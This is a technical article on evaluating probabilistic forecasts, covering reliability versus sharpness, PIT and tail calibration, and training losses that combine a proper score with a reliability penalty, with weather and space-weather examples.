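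Weisheimer and Palmer accept that a system can deserve the top grade and still have a poor average score. For example, a system might forecast an event with a base rate of one third, giving it a probability of 80 per cent in one season out of twenty and about 31 per cent in the others. If both probabilities are reliable, the system's Brier skill score is only about 0.05, but a farmer can act on the rare 80 per cent forecast with confidence.

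### A five-point scale for seasonal forecasts

A British government report had raised the question of how good seasonal forecasts were on a scale of 1 to 5, and how good they might be in 30 years. Weisheimer and Palmer built their scale from reliability diagrams. Each event is a season's temperature or rainfall falling in the top or bottom third of its long-run distribution, so the base rate is always one third. For each event and region, they plot observed frequency against forecast probability and fit a straight line, giving more weight to the probabilities the system used more often. To estimate the uncertainty in the slope, they resample the data 1,000 times, refit the line each time, and take a 75 per cent interval of the resulting slopes.

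| Grade | Meaning | Slope of the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Perfect | Range includes 1 and stays above 0.5 |
| 4 | Still very useful | Range stays at or above 0.5 but excludes 1 |
| 3 | Marginally useful | Clearly positive, but short of a 4 |
| 2 | Not useful | Indistinguishable from 0 |
| 1 | Dangerously useless | Negative |

The threshold of 0.5 comes from the Brier skill score. A forecast p improves on the base rate only if it is closer to the observed frequency than the base rate is. The frequency must therefore lie more than halfway from the base rate to p, which means a slope above 0.5.

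They graded System 4, then the seasonal model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 30 years of retrospective forecasts for 21 land regions. The forecasts covered summer and winter, two to four months ahead. For temperature, the most common grade was 4, with many 5s. Only forecasts of cold winters in northern Asia got a 2, and none got a 1. Rainfall forecasts did worse. Their most common grade was 3, followed by 5, and forecasts of dry summers got a 2 in southern Europe and a 1 in northern Europe. A northern European farmer who prepared for drought whenever System 4 raised the probability of a dry summer would have done so in the wrong years.

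The grades depend on more than reliability. Weisheimer and Palmer would give a 2 to a system that always stays close to the base rate, since it is harmless but not much use. A system whose forecasts range from 0 to 100 per cent while the event keeps happening a third of the time also has a flat line, so it gets a 2 as well, although it is not harmless. More data can also lower a grade. A slope of 0.8 with a range of 0.55 to 1.05 gets a 5, but if a longer record narrows the range to between 0.75 and 0.85, the grade falls to 4.

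### Four forecasters with flat histograms

When Gneiting and colleagues proposed their rule, they were mainly worried about people who looked only at reliability. Several published comparisons of forecasting methods had checked the point forecasts and the uniformity of the PIT values but not sharpness. The simulation described in the first section was meant to show why that is a mistake.

In this example, the outcome varies around a mean μ with variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ, while the climatological forecaster ignores it. The unfocused forecaster issues an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy shifted up or down by 1 at random. Hamill's forecaster picks at random among three forecasts. Two have the correct variance but a mean that is 0.5 too high or too low, and the third has the correct mean but a variance of 1.69.

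| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

Neither the coverage columns nor the PIT histograms distinguish the ideal forecaster from the others. The interval widths do separate the forecasters, and they rank them in the same order as the two proper scores.

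The unfocused forecaster passes because the errors cancel exactly. Measure everything relative to μ, and let Φ be the standard normal cumulative distribution function. After an upward shift the forecast is

$$\Phi_+(x)=\tfrac12\bigl[\Phi(x)+\Phi(x-1)\bigr],$$

and after a downward shift it is the same curve moved one unit to the left. Let x be the point where $\Phi_+$ reaches p. The true probability of an outcome below the forecast's p point is Φ(x) in the upward rounds and Φ(x − 1) in the downward ones. The average of the two is $\Phi_+(x)$, which is p. Hamill's forecaster isn't quite reliable even in this sense, but the cumulative frequency of the PIT values never differs from the correct one by more than 0.0032, which is too little to see in the histogram.

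A user of the unfocused forecasts would still be misled. When the forecast is centred on 2, the true mean is either 1.5 or 2.5. Values of μ near zero are more common, so 1.5 is much more likely, and the outcome averages about 1.62 rather than 2. High forecasts are too high and low forecasts are too low, but the PIT histogram stays flat because it pools them all.

Adding a sharpness criterion to the PIT test doesn't always fix it. Gneiting and colleagues constructed forecasts that pass the test and are sharper than the true distributions. To put numbers on their construction, suppose that outcomes are normally distributed around zero, with standard deviation 4 on half of all days (volatile) and 1 on the other half (calm). The forecaster issues an even mixture of zero-centred normal distributions, with standard deviations 4 and 2 on volatile days and 2 and 1 on calm days. These forecasts are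 too narrow on volatile days and too wide on calm ones, yet the PIT values are exactly uniform over all days. The forecasts' average variance is 6.25, against 8.5 for the true distributions. Someone who required only a flat PIT histogram and then chose the smallest variance would prefer these forecasts to the ideal ones.

The rule therefore needs a stricter kind of reliability than the PIT test checks for. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that, if reliability were defined strictly enough, the sharpest reliable forecast would be the ideal one, but they deliberately stated the conjecture loosely.

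Gneiting and colleagues also tried their approach on 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at the Stateline wind farm, on the border of Oregon and Washington. The best method used readings from weather stations elsewhere in the region. Its PIT histogram looked flat, its 90 per cent intervals were the narrowest (5.31 metres per second on average), and its CRPS was the lowest, at 0.97. A standard autoregressive model had a hump-shaped histogram, and its 50 per cent intervals contained 55.6 per cent of outcomes. A naive method, which added recent errors to the latest reading, had a flat histogram, and its 50 per cent intervals contained 50.9 per cent, although its PIT values were correlated over time. On the PIT test, the naive method should come second. They put the autoregressive model second because its CRPS was lower (1.12 against 1.20), so they did not strictly put reliability first.

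### Do forecasters need a separate criterion of sharpness?

Mitchell and Wallis (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, objected that the simulated example is unrealistic for time-series forecasting. Each round of the simulation is independent of the last, whereas in most economic series the recent past helps to predict the next value. A forecaster who ignores the past of such a series tends to err in the same direction several times running, which makes successive PIT values correlated. They therefore defined "complete calibration" as PIT values that are both uniform and independent. They gave a more realistic example in which existing methods did distinguish between the competing forecasts, and concluded that sharpness was not needed as a subsidiary criterion.

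Requiring independent PIT values makes the test harder to pass, but a useless forecast can still pass it. Taylor (2020), in *A Strategic Predictive Distribution for Tests of Probabilistic Calibration*, describes one that passes on any data. Each day the forecaster draws a random number u between 0 and 1, puts probability u on an impossibly low value and puts the rest on an impossibly high one. If u is 0.3, the forecast for tomorrow's temperature gives −1,000 degrees a probability of 0.3 and +1,000 degrees a probability of 0.7. Whatever temperature occurs, the forecast's cumulative probability at that temperature is 0.3. The PIT value always equals u, so the PIT values are uniform and independent because the random draws are.

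Anyone who looked at these forecasts, or at their widths or scores, would see the problem. Taylor worries that in large comparisons nobody looks, and that a rule which puts reliability first will keep such a forecast and reject a decent one that narrowly fails. One remedy is to test whether the PIT values are related to the forecast's own median. In the temperature example the median is +1,000 whenever u is below 0.5 and −1,000 whenever it is above, so the relation is obvious. Taylor doesn't rule out other ways of gaming the amended test.

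Tsyplakov (2011), in a comment also titled *Evaluating density forecasts*, criticised both sides for being vague about what reliability means. The comment includes an artificial series in which each value depends strongly on the one before, but through a function so complicated that ordinary tests find no dependence. A forecaster who issues the same standard normal distribution every time passes those tests. A forecaster who knows the function could issue distributions with a standard deviation of, say, 0.1, and their expected CRPS would be a tenth as large. The average score shows this difference, but only if someone has submitted the better forecast for comparison.

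### Calibration conditional on the forecast

Tsyplakov's own definition of reliability is auto-calibration. A forecast is auto-calibrated if, on the occasions when the forecaster issues a distribution F, the outcomes really do follow F:

$$P(Y\le y\mid F)=F(y)\quad\text{for every } y.$$

For rain forecasts, auto-calibration is reliability as the first section defined it. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, note that for yes/no events auto-calibration is equivalent to a uniform PIT, if the PIT is suitably randomised. For quantities, auto-calibration is stricter than PIT uniformity. It implies both uniform PIT values and marginal calibration, which means that the average forecast distribution matches the overall distribution of outcomes.

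A forecast can pass both of these weaker tests and still be wrong every time. Gneiting and Resin prove this with an example that has three possible outcomes, here called low, middle and high, and three forecasts that the forecaster issues equally often.

| Forecast (low, middle, high) | True probabilities |
|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 |
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |

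On average, the forecaster gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third, each happens a third of the time, and the randomised PIT values are uniform. But when the forecaster gives the middle outcome a probability of 0.5, it happens 80 per cent of the time.

Tsyplakov proved the conjecture of Gneiting and colleagues by requiring forecasts to be auto-calibrated. If the outcomes follow F whenever the forecaster issues F, the expected score on those occasions is the entropy e(F), which measures how spread out F is in the units of the chosen proper score. The average score is then the average entropy, so the sharpest auto-calibrated forecast by this measure has the best score. No forecast based on the same information can score better than the ideal one. Forecaster B's forecasts have an entropy of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is also B's Brier score. A's forecasts have an entropy of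 0.09, but A's Brier score is 0.17 because A is not calibrated.

Among auto-calibrated forecasts, putting reliability first and using a single proper score lead to the same choice. The dispute is only about forecasts that are not auto-calibrated. Tsyplakov acknowledges that a proper score already balances reliability and sharpness, and that perfect auto-calibration may be unattainable in practice. Auto-calibration is also hard to check, because a forecaster of quantities may never issue the same distribution twice, leaving no group of identical forecasts to compare with the outcomes. Analysts usually use weaker tests instead, such as the PIT histogram.

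### Reliability for extreme events

Users who care about floods or gales may want reliability where the data are thinnest. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define it with two conditions, which have to hold more and more closely as a threshold t rises towards the largest possible outcome. The forecasts must give the right probability, on average, of exceeding t:

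$$\frac{P(Y>t)}{\mathbb{E}[1-F(t)]}\to 1.$$

They must also be right about how far the outcome goes beyond t once it has exceeded it. To check this, the analyst looks only at outcomes above t and computes

$$\frac{F(Y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)},$$

which is the PIT value of the part of the forecast that lies above t. These values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Wessel and colleagues use nearly the same definition but fix t in advance, since nobody has data at the limit.

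In one example from Allen and colleagues, a forecast passes the ordinary PIT test but fails badly in the tail. The outcome is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The forecast is chosen at random on each occasion, with equal probability, to be uniform from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 2. The first forecast's PIT values fill the upper half of the histogram evenly and the second's fill the lower half, so the whole histogram is flat. But the outcome exceeds 0.9 on 10 per cent of occasions, while the forecasts give this a probability of 5 or 55 per cent, averaging 30 per cent. For exceeding 0.99, the true probability is 1 per cent and the average forecast is more than 25 per cent.

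Conversely, a fixed forecast that is correct above some high threshold and wrong below it has perfect tail calibration but fails the PIT test. Auto-calibration, unlike passing the PIT test, implies tail calibration. The climatological forecast is auto-calibrated, so it is also reliable for extremes, in that it gives their correct long-run frequency.

Allen and colleagues examined 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They compared the European Centre's raw ensemble with two statistical corrections of it, one using a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value distribution, which has a heavier tail. Both corrections made the forecasts much more reliable overall. For heavy rain, however, the logistic version was still badly unreliable because its tail was too light, while the other version did far better. The logistic version's CRPS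 was about 1 per cent better, so anyone choosing by that score alone would have picked the version that understates the chance of extreme rain.

In formal tests of the heavier-tailed version, the amounts above the threshold were consistent with the forecasts when the threshold was 15 millimetres, but not when it was 5 or 10. The tests treat all the forecasts as independent, which is doubtful for neighbouring stations on the same day.

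Choosing another proper score would not solve the problem in general. Allen and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that, for any proper score, some forecast with the wrong tail has an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. They extend the result to evaluations that use several scores at once. This is probably the strongest argument for checking reliability separately, because a single score can miss an error in the tail that matters a great deal to users. It also complicates the rule of putting reliability first, because there is more than one kind of reliability to choose from. When Wessel and colleagues trained models to be more reliable for extreme wind speeds, the forecasts of ordinary wind speeds became less reliable.

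### Reliability as a hard constraint

Besides testing finished forecasts for reliability, a developer can build reliability into the model by requiring the fitted parameters to meet it. Van Schaeybroeck and Vannitsem (2014), in *Ensemble post‐processing using member‐by‐member approaches*, did this for weather ensembles. Their method adjusts each member individually. The corrected ensemble mean is a linear function of the original mean (or of the means of several predictors), and the corrected spread is a linear function of the original spread. They choose the coefficients by maximum likelihood.

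They impose two reliability conditions. Climatological reliability means that the forecasts vary as much in total as the observations do. Ensemble reliability means that the squared error of the ensemble mean matches the variance of the ensemble. Write M for the corrected mean, s² for the corrected ensemble variance and y for the observation. On average over many forecasts,

$$\operatorname{var}(M)+\overline{s^2}=\operatorname{var}(y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\overline{(y-M)^2}=\overline{s^2}.$$

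For example, if observed temperatures have a variance of 4 and the corrected mean has a variance of 1.44, the average ensemble variance and the mean squared error must both be 2.56.

If the forecasts have no overall bias, the variance of y is the variance of M, plus the mean squared error, plus twice the covariance between M and the error. Substituting the two conditions together makes that covariance zero, so stretching or shrinking the corrected mean would not improve it on average. The conditions don't guarantee an informative forecast, because an ensemble that reproduces the climate every day also meets both. To get one, the method uses the likelihood to choose the best-fitting correction among those that the conditions allow.

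Van Schaeybroeck and Vannitsem tested several corrections on two simplified chaotic systems. Correcting the ensemble spread improved the forecasts only when they imposed the reliability conditions. With those conditions, it raised the CRPS-based skill score much more than the traditional correction of the ensemble mean did, and the gain lasted far beyond the time in which small errors double. This method did as well as or better than the benchmark, which fits a normal distribution to each forecast. It also preserved the rank correlations between places, times and variables, because it adjusts the existing ensemble members instead of replacing them with a formula.

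In these experiments the constraint improved accuracy, so putting reliability first need not worsen the score. But the conditions apply only to averages over all forecasts and are much weaker than auto-calibration. An ensemble can meet both and still be too narrow on volatile days and too wide on calm ones.

### Climatology and the near miss

A climatological forecast is perfectly reliable but tells nobody anything new, which is the oldest objection to putting reliability first. The usual reply is that the rule then compares reliable forecasts on sharpness, so any sharper forecast that is also reliable ranks above climatology. In the simulation, climatology's 90 per cent intervals were 41 per cent wider than the ideal forecaster's.

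The reply works only if some informative forecast passes. Suppose a fourth forecaster, D, sorts the occasions as well as A but says 0.81 and 0.19 when the true frequencies are 0.8 and 0.2. D's Brier score is 0.1601, against 0.25 for C, who always says 0.5. Read literally, the rule disqualifies D and selects C. D's error would go unnoticed in a short record, but after about 6,400 forecasts of 0.81, the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency would typically be two standard errors, and a long enough record would reveal the error with near certainty. Since hardly any real forecaster is exactly reliable, a strict rule would eventually reject nearly everyone except the climatologist, and would do so more often as the data improved.

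Few supporters of the rule would go that far. Weisheimer and Palmer would rate a forecast with a well-established slope of 0.8 as a 4 and a climatology-like one as a 2, which ranks a somewhat unreliable but informative forecast well above a reliable but uninformative one. In practice the entry condition needs a tolerance, and someone has to choose its size. A tolerance of 0.02 would admit D and exclude A, while one of 0.1 would admit both, and A would then win on sharpness with forecasts that are worse than D's. The judge could avoid a hard cut-off by penalising unreliability in proportion to its size, but would then have to decide how heavy the penalty should be.

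## The case for a weighted sum of accuracy and reliability

A judge who adds a penalty for unreliability to the score needs no cut-off. Forecaster D says 0.81 when the true frequency is 0.80, so adding λ times the reliability term to the Brier score raises D's score by only 0.0001λ. D still scores better than C, the constant forecaster, until λ reaches about 900. In 2018, researchers in space weather and in ordinary weather forecasting proposed training forecast models on a sum of this kind, apparently without knowing of each other's work.

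### Adding a spread to a single-valued forecast

Many models in physics and engineering produce a single number with no estimate of its uncertainty. Camporeale, Chu and colleagues (2018), in *On the generation of probabilistic forecasts from deterministic models*, address this problem in space weather, where most operational models are of this kind. Running an ensemble would give a distribution but is often too slow for real-time use, so their method learns the uncertainty from the model's past errors. They argue that reliability matters as much as accuracy, because over- or underconfidence introduces a systematic bias that users can't easily allow for.

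*Accuracy-Reliability Cost Function for Empirical Variance Estimation* (Camporeale, 2018) introduced the method, and *Estimation of Accurate and Calibrated Uncertainties in Deterministic models* (Camporeale and Carè, 2020) developed it further. The method later became known as ACCRUE, for "accurate and reliable uncertainty estimate".

The existing model supplies the central forecast μ, which training never changes. The forecast distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so only σ is left to learn. For each past case i, the developer computes the error $\varepsilon_i=y_i-\mu_i$. A small neural network then takes the model's inputs x and returns a spread σ(x). Training adjusts the network to minimise

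$$L=\beta\,\overline{\text{CRPS}}+(1-\beta)\,\text{RS},$$

where the bar denotes the average over N past cases, RS is a reliability score, and β is a weight between 0 and 1. The network matters because it ties the spread to the inputs. If each past case simply had its own best σ, the developer would have no spread for a new case.

For a normal forecast the CRPS has a closed form:

$$\text{CRPS}=\sigma\left[\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\text{erf}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)+\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)-\frac1{\sqrt\pi}\right].$$

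Here erf is the error function, and erf(|ε|/√2σ) is the probability that a normal variable falls within |ε| of its mean. Camporeale and Carè prefer the CRPS to the logarithmic score partly because, as σ shrinks to zero, the CRPS approaches the absolute error, while the logarithmic score grows without limit unless the central forecast is exactly right. They also found that the CRPS treats over- and underconfidence much more symmetrically than the logarithmic score does.

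### The reliability score

Reliability is a property of a whole record, so RS pools all the cases. It first divides each error by its own forecast spread, which gives the standardised error $\eta_i=\varepsilon_i/(\sqrt2\,\sigma_i)$. If the forecasts are right, a standardised error is at most η with probability ½(1 + erf η). Let C(η) be the share of the N standardised errors that are actually at most η. The reliability score is the squared distance between the two curves:

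$$\text{RS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\Bigl[\tfrac12\bigl(1+\text{erf}\,\eta\bigr)-C(\eta)\Bigr]^2d\eta .$$

The CRPS measures the same kind of distance for a single outcome. C is constant between neighbouring errors, so one can integrate piece by piece and add up. With the errors sorted from lowest to highest, the result is

$$\text{RS}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{\eta_i}{N}\bigl(\text{erf}\,\eta_i+1\bigr)-\frac{(2i-1)\,\eta_i}{N^2}+\frac{e^{-\eta_i^2}}{\sqrt\pi\,N}\right]-\frac12\sqrt{\frac2\pi}.$$

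A training algorithm can evaluate and differentiate this cheaply, without bins.

Since ½(1 + erf η) is also the PIT value of a normal forecast, RS is a numerical version of the test for a flat PIT histogram. It is smallest when the sorted PIT values are evenly spaced, at (i − ½)/N. RS gives the tails extra weight because it integrates over errors instead of probabilities. The same gap between the curves, over the same small range of probability, counts about fifteen times as much at the forecast's 99th percentile as at its median.

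Changing the spread of a forecast can't change the sign of its error. If the central forecast is too low on 70 per cent of occasions, 70 per cent of the PIT values will be above one half whatever spreads the network produces, so RS can't approach zero. Camporeale and colleagues note that the method responds to a poor central forecast by widening the distribution. When positive and negative errors are about equally common, suitable spreads can make the standardised errors look normally distributed even if the raw errors are not.

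### Two models with the same logarithmic score

Camporeale and Carè motivate the extra term with an example. They drew 1,000 errors from normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviation x + ½, where x lies between 0 and 1. One model issues exactly these distributions, and its reliability diagram is almost a straight diagonal. They then gave a second model a different spread $\tilde\sigma$ for each point, chosen so that the logarithmic score stays the same:

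$$\log\tilde\sigma+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2}=\log\sigma+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For a fixed error ε, the logarithmic score is best when the forecast standard deviation σ equals |ε|, and it gets worse on either side. Almost every score can therefore come from two standard deviations, one smaller than |ε| and one larger. If the true standard deviation is 1 and the error is 0.5, for example, a forecast standard deviation of about 0.31 gives the same score as the true one. A second model that made this swap for every forecast would have the same average score as the true model, 0.4, but its reliability diagram would be far from the diagonal. About 68 per cent of errors are smaller than the true standard deviation, and all of these are larger than the second model's, so the share of errors within one standard deviation falls to about 32 per cent.

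They also gradually moved the spreads from the true values towards |ε|. The logarithmic score improved from 0.45 to 0.07 while reliability got steadily worse. They conclude that a good score doesn't ensure reliability unless the objective enforces it.

In both demonstrations, the altered spreads depend on errors that have already happened, so nobody could have issued those forecasts. This weakness doesn't affect the narrower point that forecasts with equal scores can differ in reliability, because that point follows from Murphy's decomposition. A separate question is whether accuracy and reliability still conflict when the spread may depend only on the inputs.

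### Why the reliability score can't work alone

Camporeale and Carè call RS a regularisation term, meaning an addition that restrains the main objective, because RS doesn't determine the individual spreads. It depends only on the collection of ratios between errors and spreads, and many different sets of spreads produce the same collection.

Suppose the errors in two cases are 1 and 2 degrees. With spreads of 2 and 1 degrees, the errors are 0.5 and 2 standard deviations. With spreads of 0.5 and 4 degrees, they are 2 and 0.5 standard deviations. RS is the same for both pairs of spreads, although the first pair gives the larger error the narrower distribution. The average CRPS differs, at 1.06 degrees for the first pair and 1.03 for the second. Because of the same weakness in RS, a forecaster can ignore the inputs altogether over a long record and still score well. If the errors pooled over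 all cases happen to be normal, one constant spread gives a nearly perfect RS, just as the climatological forecaster gets a flat PIT histogram.

The CRPS alone has a unique best spread for each error, but it is a strange one. Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives

$$\sigma=\frac{|\varepsilon|}{\sqrt{\log 2}}\approx1.20\,|\varepsilon| .$$

Every error would then be 0.83 standard deviations in size, and every PIT value would be close to either 0.2 or 0.8. RS is lowest when the PIT values are evenly distributed, so the two terms can't both reach their minimum if the spreads can vary freely with the errors. Camporeale and Carè set out to balance these conflicting terms.

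They use "regularisation" more loosely than is usual in machine learning, where a regulariser keeps a model from fitting noise. RS can't serve as the main objective because it has no unique minimum, but this doesn't show that it prevents overfitting. Camporeale also used a standard regulariser, a penalty on the size of the network's weights, which Camporeale and colleagues needed only in their experiments with a single input.

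### How the weight is set

The CRPS has the units of the forecast quantity and RS has none, so a fixed β would mean different things for temperatures in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Camporeale's rule is

$$\beta=\frac{\text{RS}_{\min}}{\overline{\text{CRPS}}_{\min}+\text{RS}_{\min}},$$

where the minima are the lowest values each term could reach if every σ were free. Substituting this into the loss gives

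$$L=\frac{\overline{\text{CRPS}}_{\min}\,\text{RS}_{\min}}{\overline{\text{CRPS}}_{\min}+\text{RS}_{\min}}\left[\frac{\overline{\text{CRPS}}}{\overline{\text{CRPS}}_{\min}}+\frac{\text{RS}}{\text{RS}_{\min}}\right].$$

The factor in front doesn't depend on the spreads, so training minimises the bracket. Both ratios in the bracket are dimensionless, so the choice of temperature unit doesn't affect the fit. With a mean absolute error of 1 °C, β is about 0.40. In Fahrenheit, the same errors average 1.8 °F and β falls to 0.27, but the fitted spreads are equivalent to those in Celsius.

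The papers give the minimum CRPS as $\frac{\sqrt{\log4}}{2N}\sum\varepsilon_i$, or 0.589 times the mean error. The sum must be over absolute errors, because otherwise positive and negative errors would cancel and an unbiased model would have a minimum near zero. The constant is also slightly off, because the printed expression leaves out the error function. When $\sigma=|\varepsilon|/\sqrt{\log2}$, the last two terms of the CRPS formula cancel, leaving |ε| × erf(0.589), which is 0.595|ε|. The omission has little practical effect, changing β in the Celsius example from 0.401 to 0.404.

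Whether the formula for RS includes its last constant matters much more. The exact minimum of RS shrinks towards zero as the record grows, and with 100 cases it is already below 0.0001. Using this minimum in the rule would give reliability more than 99.9 per cent of the weight in the Celsius example. Camporeale avoids this by dropping the constant. This doesn't change which spreads minimise RS, but it raises the minimum to about 0.4, and that value goes into β. The balance between accuracy and reliability therefore depends on a constant unrelated to how much users value either.

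A simple case illustrates the balance between the two parts. Suppose the errors are normal with the same spread everywhere, the record is long, and every forecast standard deviation is 0.75 of the true one. On the scale of the bracket, this overconfidence raises the CRPS part by 0.021 and the RS part by 0.024, so including the RS part slightly more than doubles the increase. If every forecast standard deviation is twice the true one, the CRPS part rises by 0.193 and the RS part by 0.081, so including the RS part adds only 42 per cent. The rule penalises overconfidence more heavily than the CRPS alone does, which some users will want, though Camporeale doesn't present this as a reason for the rule.

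Camporeale and colleagues describe the choice as a heuristic and accept that some applications may need other weights. Camporeale and Carè suggest that β might become a learnable parameter. The loss is linear in β, however, so minimising over β as well would put all the weight on the smaller term unless some further condition were imposed.

### Skewed errors and a search for the weight

A normal distribution centred on the model's output can't represent a model that usually forecasts too low. Bandy, Camporeale and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate and Reliable Uncertainty Estimates for Deterministic Predictions*, therefore extended ACCRUE to two skewed distributions. One is the two-piece normal, which joins two half-normal curves at the central forecast, with standard deviation $\sigma_1$ below it and $\sigma_2$ above. The outcome then exceeds the central forecast with probability $\sigma_2/(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)$,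 so $\sigma_1=1$ and $\sigma_2=3$ would suit a model that is too low three times out of four. The other is the asymmetric Laplace distribution, which joins two exponential curves back to back and has heavier tails. For both, the network learns two numbers for each set of inputs instead of one. They chose distributions with closed formulas for the CRPS and the cumulative probability because training evaluates and differentiates the loss many times.

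Dividing by σ no longer puts all the errors on a common scale, so they compute RS from the PIT values $u_i$ directly:

$$\text{RS}=\int_0^1\bigl[u-C(u)\bigr]^2du=\frac13-u_N+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i^2+\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}i^2\,(u_{i+1}-u_i),$$

with the PIT values sorted and C(u) the share of them that are at most u. This version works for any continuous distribution, but it gives up the extra weight on the tails. They expect RS to be harder to minimise, and less effective as a regulariser, when the errors don't follow the assumed distribution.

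The rule for β had to change too, since the CRPS now depends on two parameters and may have no simple minimum. Bandy and colleagues train the network with β = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and keep the value with the smallest

$$\sqrt{\overline{\text{CRPS}}^2+\text{RS}^2}$$

on the training data. This brings back the dependence on units that the original rule had removed. Suppose one network has a CRPS of 0.83 °C and an RS of 0.15, and another has 0.84 °C and 0.02. The distances are 0.843 and 0.840, so the search prefers the more reliable network. In Fahrenheit they become 1.502 and 1.512, and it prefers the other. For pressure in pascals, where a typical error might be a hundred or more, RS would hardly count at all. Dividing the CRPS by the mean absolute error of the central forecast before the search would solve the problem.

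A search that can return different weights also makes the final losses hard to compare. For temperature forecasts at Denver airport, Bandy and colleagues report a total loss of 0.7998 with the two-piece normal and 0.7495 with the asymmetric Laplace. The separate CRPS and RS values imply that β was about 0.8 for the two-piece normal and 0.5 for the asymmetric Laplace. With β = 0.8 for both, the totals would be nearly equal, at 0.7998 and 0.7985.

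(The reported RS values are about 0.67, although the formula can't exceed 1/3. They would make sense if the computation left out $\frac13-u_N$, which is close to −2/3 in a long record. Both models would then be very reliable. Leaving out these terms would also affect the search for β, because the distance squares RS.)

### Miscalibration penalties in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters start from an ensemble whose spread is usually too small and correct it statistically. *Enforcing Calibration in Ensemble Postprocessing* (Wilks, 2018) shares the aim set by Gneiting and colleagues, which is to produce the sharpest forecasts that are still reliable. Wilks argues, as Wessel and colleagues later do, that fitting the correction to a proper score doesn't guarantee reliability, and therefore adds a miscalibration penalty to the score.

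Wilks tried this on forecasts of minimum temperature and wind speed, using corrections that adjust each ensemble member. Oghbaei and Arsenault (2026), in *A Novel Member-By-Member Postprocessing Framework for Ensemble Temperature Forecasts*, give the standard formula for such a correction, which in simplified notation is

$$x'_m=a+b\,\bar x+\Bigl(c_1+\frac{c_2}{s}\Bigr)(x_m-\bar x).$$

Here $x_m$ is one member, $\bar x$ is the ensemble mean and $s$ is the ensemble's spread. The corrected spread is $c_1s+c_2$. The same four coefficients apply to every day in the record, so they can hardly reproduce the true distribution each time, and the fit has to be a compromise. Van Schaeybroeck and Vannitsem, who devised this correction, required the coefficients to meet a reliability condition. Wilks's penalty is a softer version of that requirement, which allows a small loss of reliability if the score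 improves enough.

Wilks's measure of miscalibration applies to discrete forecast distributions. For continuous ones, Wessel and colleagues minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}S(F_i,y_i)+\gamma\,\text{MCB},\qquad \text{MCB}=\int_0^1\bigl|\hat H(u)-u\bigr|\,du,$$

where S is a proper score, γ ≥ 0 is the weight of the penalty, and $\hat H(u)$ is the share of PIT values that are at most u. To compute MCB they sort the PIT values and average the distances between the i-th value and i/n. For PIT values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the targets are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the penalty is 0.175. MCB is close to the RS of Bandy and colleagues, with absolute gaps in place of squared ones. Wessel and colleagues also tried other distances and found similar results, but this one gave the training algorithm a smoother objective.

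They give no formula for γ, which they say has no direct interpretation and must be chosen by exploratory analysis. If S is the CRPS, γ has the units of the forecast quantity, so a weight of 5 for wind speed in metres per second becomes 18 in kilometres per hour. With the logarithmic score, γ does not depend on the units, because changing them only adds a constant to the score.

### A penalty for extremes

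MCB pools all the PIT values, so it can be small while the forecasts of gales are badly wrong. Wessel and colleagues built a second penalty, TMCB, for outcomes above a threshold t. It combines the two conditions for tail calibration in one number. Let $\hat O_t$ be the number of outcomes that exceeded t divided by the number that the forecasts implied, which is the sum of their exceedance probabilities. Let $z_{(1)}$ to $z_{(n_t)}$ be the sorted PIT values of the part of each forecast above t, for the $n_t$ occasions when the outcome exceeded it. Then

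$$\text{TMCB}\approx\frac1{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}\left|\hat O_t\,z_{(i)}-\frac{i}{n_t}\right|.$$

Suppose the forecasts implied five gales and four occurred, with tail PIT values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The forecasts were right about the strength of the gales but overstated their frequency. Then $\hat O_t$ is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.125, all of it due to the wrong frequency. A penalty on the tail PIT values alone would be zero here. Wessel and colleagues tried such a penalty and found it severely damaged the forecasts in other respects.

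An alternative for those who prefer a single proper score uses the threshold-weighted CRPS, which adds up Brier scores only over thresholds above t. Adding γ times this score to the ordinary CRPS gives a strictly proper score that weights thresholds above t by 1 + γ, which draws the fit towards extremes. But the combined score rewards resolution in the tail as well as reliability, so it doesn't guarantee tail calibration either.

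### When the penalty leaves the optimum unchanged

MCB and TMCB are not averages of proper scores, but Wessel and colleagues point out that both are zero for the true distribution G, which also has the best expected score. If S is strictly proper and the model family contains G, every other member F therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,S(F)+\gamma\,\text{MCB}(F)\;>\;\mathbb{E}\,S(G)+\gamma\,\text{MCB}(G)$$

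for every γ ≥ 0. However heavy the penalty, the true distribution remains the unique optimum. The same reasoning covers ACCRUE for any β above zero, if the errors really are normal around the central forecast and the network can represent their true spread.

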